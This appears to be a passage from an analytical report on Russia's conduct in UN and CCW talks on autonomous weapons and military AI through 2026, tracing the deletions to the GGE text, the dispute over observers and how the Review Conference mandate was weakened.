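Russia did not get the procedural meeting it had asked for, but it lost little by attending, since the participants reached no consensus on measures. Most agreed only that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next. No available source shows whether a successor to resolution 80/58 followed that autumn.

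The Disarmament Commission probably would not have achieved more. It works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement there just as Russia could, and Washington had already said that it would reject UN efforts to control AI. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote on the resolution about the Commission's report, and the First Committee passed the resolution by 168 to 1. Russia could accept a deadlock more easily than most states because it wants no new restrictions. States that want restrictions have little reason to move the discussion to the Commission.

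### When Russia uses a majority

Russia is willing to use the Assembly's majority for its own proposals. On the day of the AI votes in December 2025, the Assembly also adopted a resolution that Russia promotes on not being the first to place weapons in outer space. It passed by 123 votes to 52, with 5 abstentions, and met far more opposition than the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI.

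The space resolution urges an early start to substantive work on a draft treaty that Russia and China introduced in 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller negotiating body that works by consensus. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons similarly urged the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument. Russia accepts this kind of pressure from a majority when it concerns a treaty Russia has proposed.

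## What has Russia done in the CCW, the forum it prefers?

Russia takes part in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons and has accepted several of their results, none of them binding. It has also used the consensus rule to keep the talks from becoming treaty negotiations, most recently at the November 2026 Review Conference.

### Russia's position before the first summit

Russia went along with the GGE's early work. The CCW parties created the group in 2016, as Leonov (2026) notes in *«Контроль невозможен»*, an article for the Russian news site Lenta.ru. The group agreed on its 11 guiding principles in 2019. Both steps needed consensus, so Russia must at least have chosen not to block them. But the principles did not oblige Russia to give up any weapon.

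Many countries wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but a CCW meeting in December 2021 ended without one after eight years of debate. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the ban's opponents.

That was two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and fourteen months before the summit in The Hague, so exclusion from REAIM cannot have caused Russia's opposition. The other four opponents all later attended REAIM summits, and the United Kingdom co-hosted one. The available accounts do not show how Russia behaved in the GGE in 2022, between the invasion and the first summit. Russia may have hardened its position that year, but the basic position was already in place.

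### What Russia and the United States removed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties, including Russia, gave the GGE three years to "consider and formulate by consensus" the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines. Russia took part in the group's meetings, which ran for 30 days over those three years. The chair was Robert in den Bosch, an ambassador from the Netherlands, which had held the first REAIM summit without Russia. He wrote a draft that states revised from session to session.

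The final session began on 31 August 2026. Most countries supported the draft, but Russia and the United States proposed late changes and deletions, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. According to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

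According to the Post, the two delegations took out a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists further cuts, which it attributes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States":

- References to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible.
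- References to design and development, so that the text says less about what states must do before a weapon is ready for use.
- The reference to ethical considerations.
- References to international law in general, which the final text narrows to international humanitarian law. This leaves less room for human rights law, which Russia also opposes applying to military AI.

Russia had rejected the same four terms in 2025: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. This is good evidence that Russia influenced the text, although neither account shows which of the two delegations proposed each deletion.

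The report kept some of the substance. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report also requires that the use and anticipated effects of such weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. This requirement keeps part of the idea behind "predictable" without using the word.

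Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Austria still saw the report as a basis for negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch, which counted 76 states in favour of starting them, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties.

### How Russia explains its conduct

The Russian mission in Geneva did not comment to Reuters during the September session, and the foreign ministry did not answer the Post. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy who was not speaking for the government, defended Russia's position. He told Leonov that Russia and the United States had been trying to repair the document by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. He said other participants had diluted it with human rights and ethics. Russia valued human dignity, he said, but he asked how anyone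 could turn it into specific treaty provisions.

That is a fair question about ethics, since a clause telling armies to consider ethics would be hard to enforce. But it does not explain why the two delegations removed the human review of targets, because a rule that a person must check each target before an attack is about as specific as a treaty provision can be.

At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate welcomed the consensus report and acknowledged the chair's part in it. Russia hoped the Review Conference would endorse the report and give the GGE a new mandate, but said the group "should remain a forum for discussions". The delegate said Russia's position on new restrictions had not changed, and promised to work constructively.

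Russia had therefore said two months in advance that it wanted talks, not negotiations. Austria took the opposite view, warning that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues".

### The dispute over observers

The Review Conference nearly stalled over who could speak. On 12 and 13 November, the week before it opened, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would agree to the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single segment at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained of a breach, the whole segment would have to stop.

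Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian delegate said that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer". But the conditions also covered civil society groups, which could have lost their turn to speak because of an EU diplomat's remarks.

Ireland, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that it would let one delegation take over the conference president's powers. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama, which are outside the EU, also objected.

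On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, Arete News reported from the opening session in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks went ahead informally to get around the veto and that Russia kept observers out.

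Russia calls REAIM "non-inclusive", so its treatment of the observers looks inconsistent. Russia could partly defend it by pointing out that the EU is not a state and that all 27 of its members belong to the CCW and could speak for themselves, whereas nobody could speak for Russia in The Hague or Seoul. Russia has also long held that governments should run these discussions.

Russia also wanted any state to be able to silence observers for being "political", which in practice meant criticising Russia's war. Its complaint about REAIM implies that the war is a bad reason to keep Russia out of a summit on military AI. If so, it is hard to see why criticism of the war would justify silencing observers at a conference on weapons.

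### How the mandate changed

Before the conference, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says that the Ireland-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. A protocol is a separate treaty attached to the CCW and binds only the states that accept it.

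A clear majority at the conference first backed a proposal with a later deadline, 2028. The wording then weakened in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces:

| Time | Proposed wording | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | States commit to bargaining over a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The GGE could end up repeating its 2023 mandate |
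| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law | Still a treaty, but mostly a restatement of existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Some parts may bind, but states no longer promise a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Bans are on the table, but the result may bind nobody |
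| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Drafting goes on with no promise of bans or binding force |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the intermediate wordings come from closed meetings. Other reports support Løvold's account of the outcome. The experts are to report back in 2028, and the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to Politico's reporting in Stanciuc.

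Russia reportedly refused two expressions in the 2:00 text, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second refusal is odd because Russia was objecting, at least for this class of weapon, to the purpose stated in the treaty's full name, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty. The earlier change from "protocol" to "instrument" was a more serious loss for supporters of a treaty, because an instrument can also be a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" has been removed as well, so they can cite nothing in the mandate when another state says that guidelines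 are enough.

Even so, the new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The GGE now has to draft an instrument and not just its elements, while Russia had asked only for a forum for discussions. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, but the conference settled on two years and left the legal form open. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Half empty seems more accurate, since Russia or any other party can still block whatever the group produces in 2028.

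No available source gives Russia's own explanation of the November result. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic. The claim may well have been true, since it fits what Russia had said in September, but it may also have been a useful tactic.

### Other opponents of binding rules

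Russia was the last reported holdout on the night of 20 November, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. South Korea is one of REAIM's two founders, so a government can promote "responsible" military AI and still not want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the six months before September. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines, and Russia, India and Turkey supported this. The United States also lobbied at least six governments through formal diplomatic channels to back its position on the draft.

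Not all of the 50 states that had called for a mandate supported it firmly. In Geneva, France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The conference therefore probably would not have launched strong treaty negotiations even if Russia had given way, but it might have adopted the 2:00 text, which referred to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's refusal also meant that other reluctant governments did not have to block that text themselves, though it is unknown whether any would have.

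### Does the consensus rule help or block regulation?

Critics think the rule now serves mainly to prevent new law. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible", which rewards any state willing to withhold agreement. *Killer robots: the terrifying rise of algorithmic warfare*, an article on CIVICUS Lens, a civil society alliance's website, accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of persistently using the rule this way.

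The parties to the CCW adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, which shows that the consensus rule can produce a treaty when no major power objects strongly enough. The protocol deals mostly with clearing up after the fighting. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is slightly too harsh given the 2003 protocol.

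The history of landmines partly supports the defence that a treaty needs the main military powers. Campaigners often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, as a model for autonomous weapons. Russia never joined it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving, because they feared Russia and did not want to give up a weapon it still had. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia could lose members for the same reason.

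In den Bosch made a more modest case for the CCW in September, arguing that it lets states with different security outlooks and technical abilities deal with each other directly. The GGE's report shows that this can produce common language, though it is limited. Russia and the United States have both accepted a text that says the law requires human control and judgement over these weapons, while Russia has not endorsed any REAIM document.

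But this defence works only if the reluctant powers might eventually agree to something. Russia has opposed new restrictions since at least 2021, and more time may not change its position.

Russia does not need a veto to protect its own freedom, since it could let other states adopt a protocol and decline to join. Blocking the negotiations also stops willing states from binding themselves within the CCW. Russia probably worries that a protocol would become the standard by which others judged its weapons, even if it did not join.

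The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would have been enough to start them if the CCW decided by simple majority, though they fall well short of two-thirds. Some supporters of a treaty now want to pursue it outside the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process", and Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about rules would have to pursue them in another forum. Russia calls this counterproductive, but its refusal to negotiate in Geneva has given those states a stronger reason to do it.
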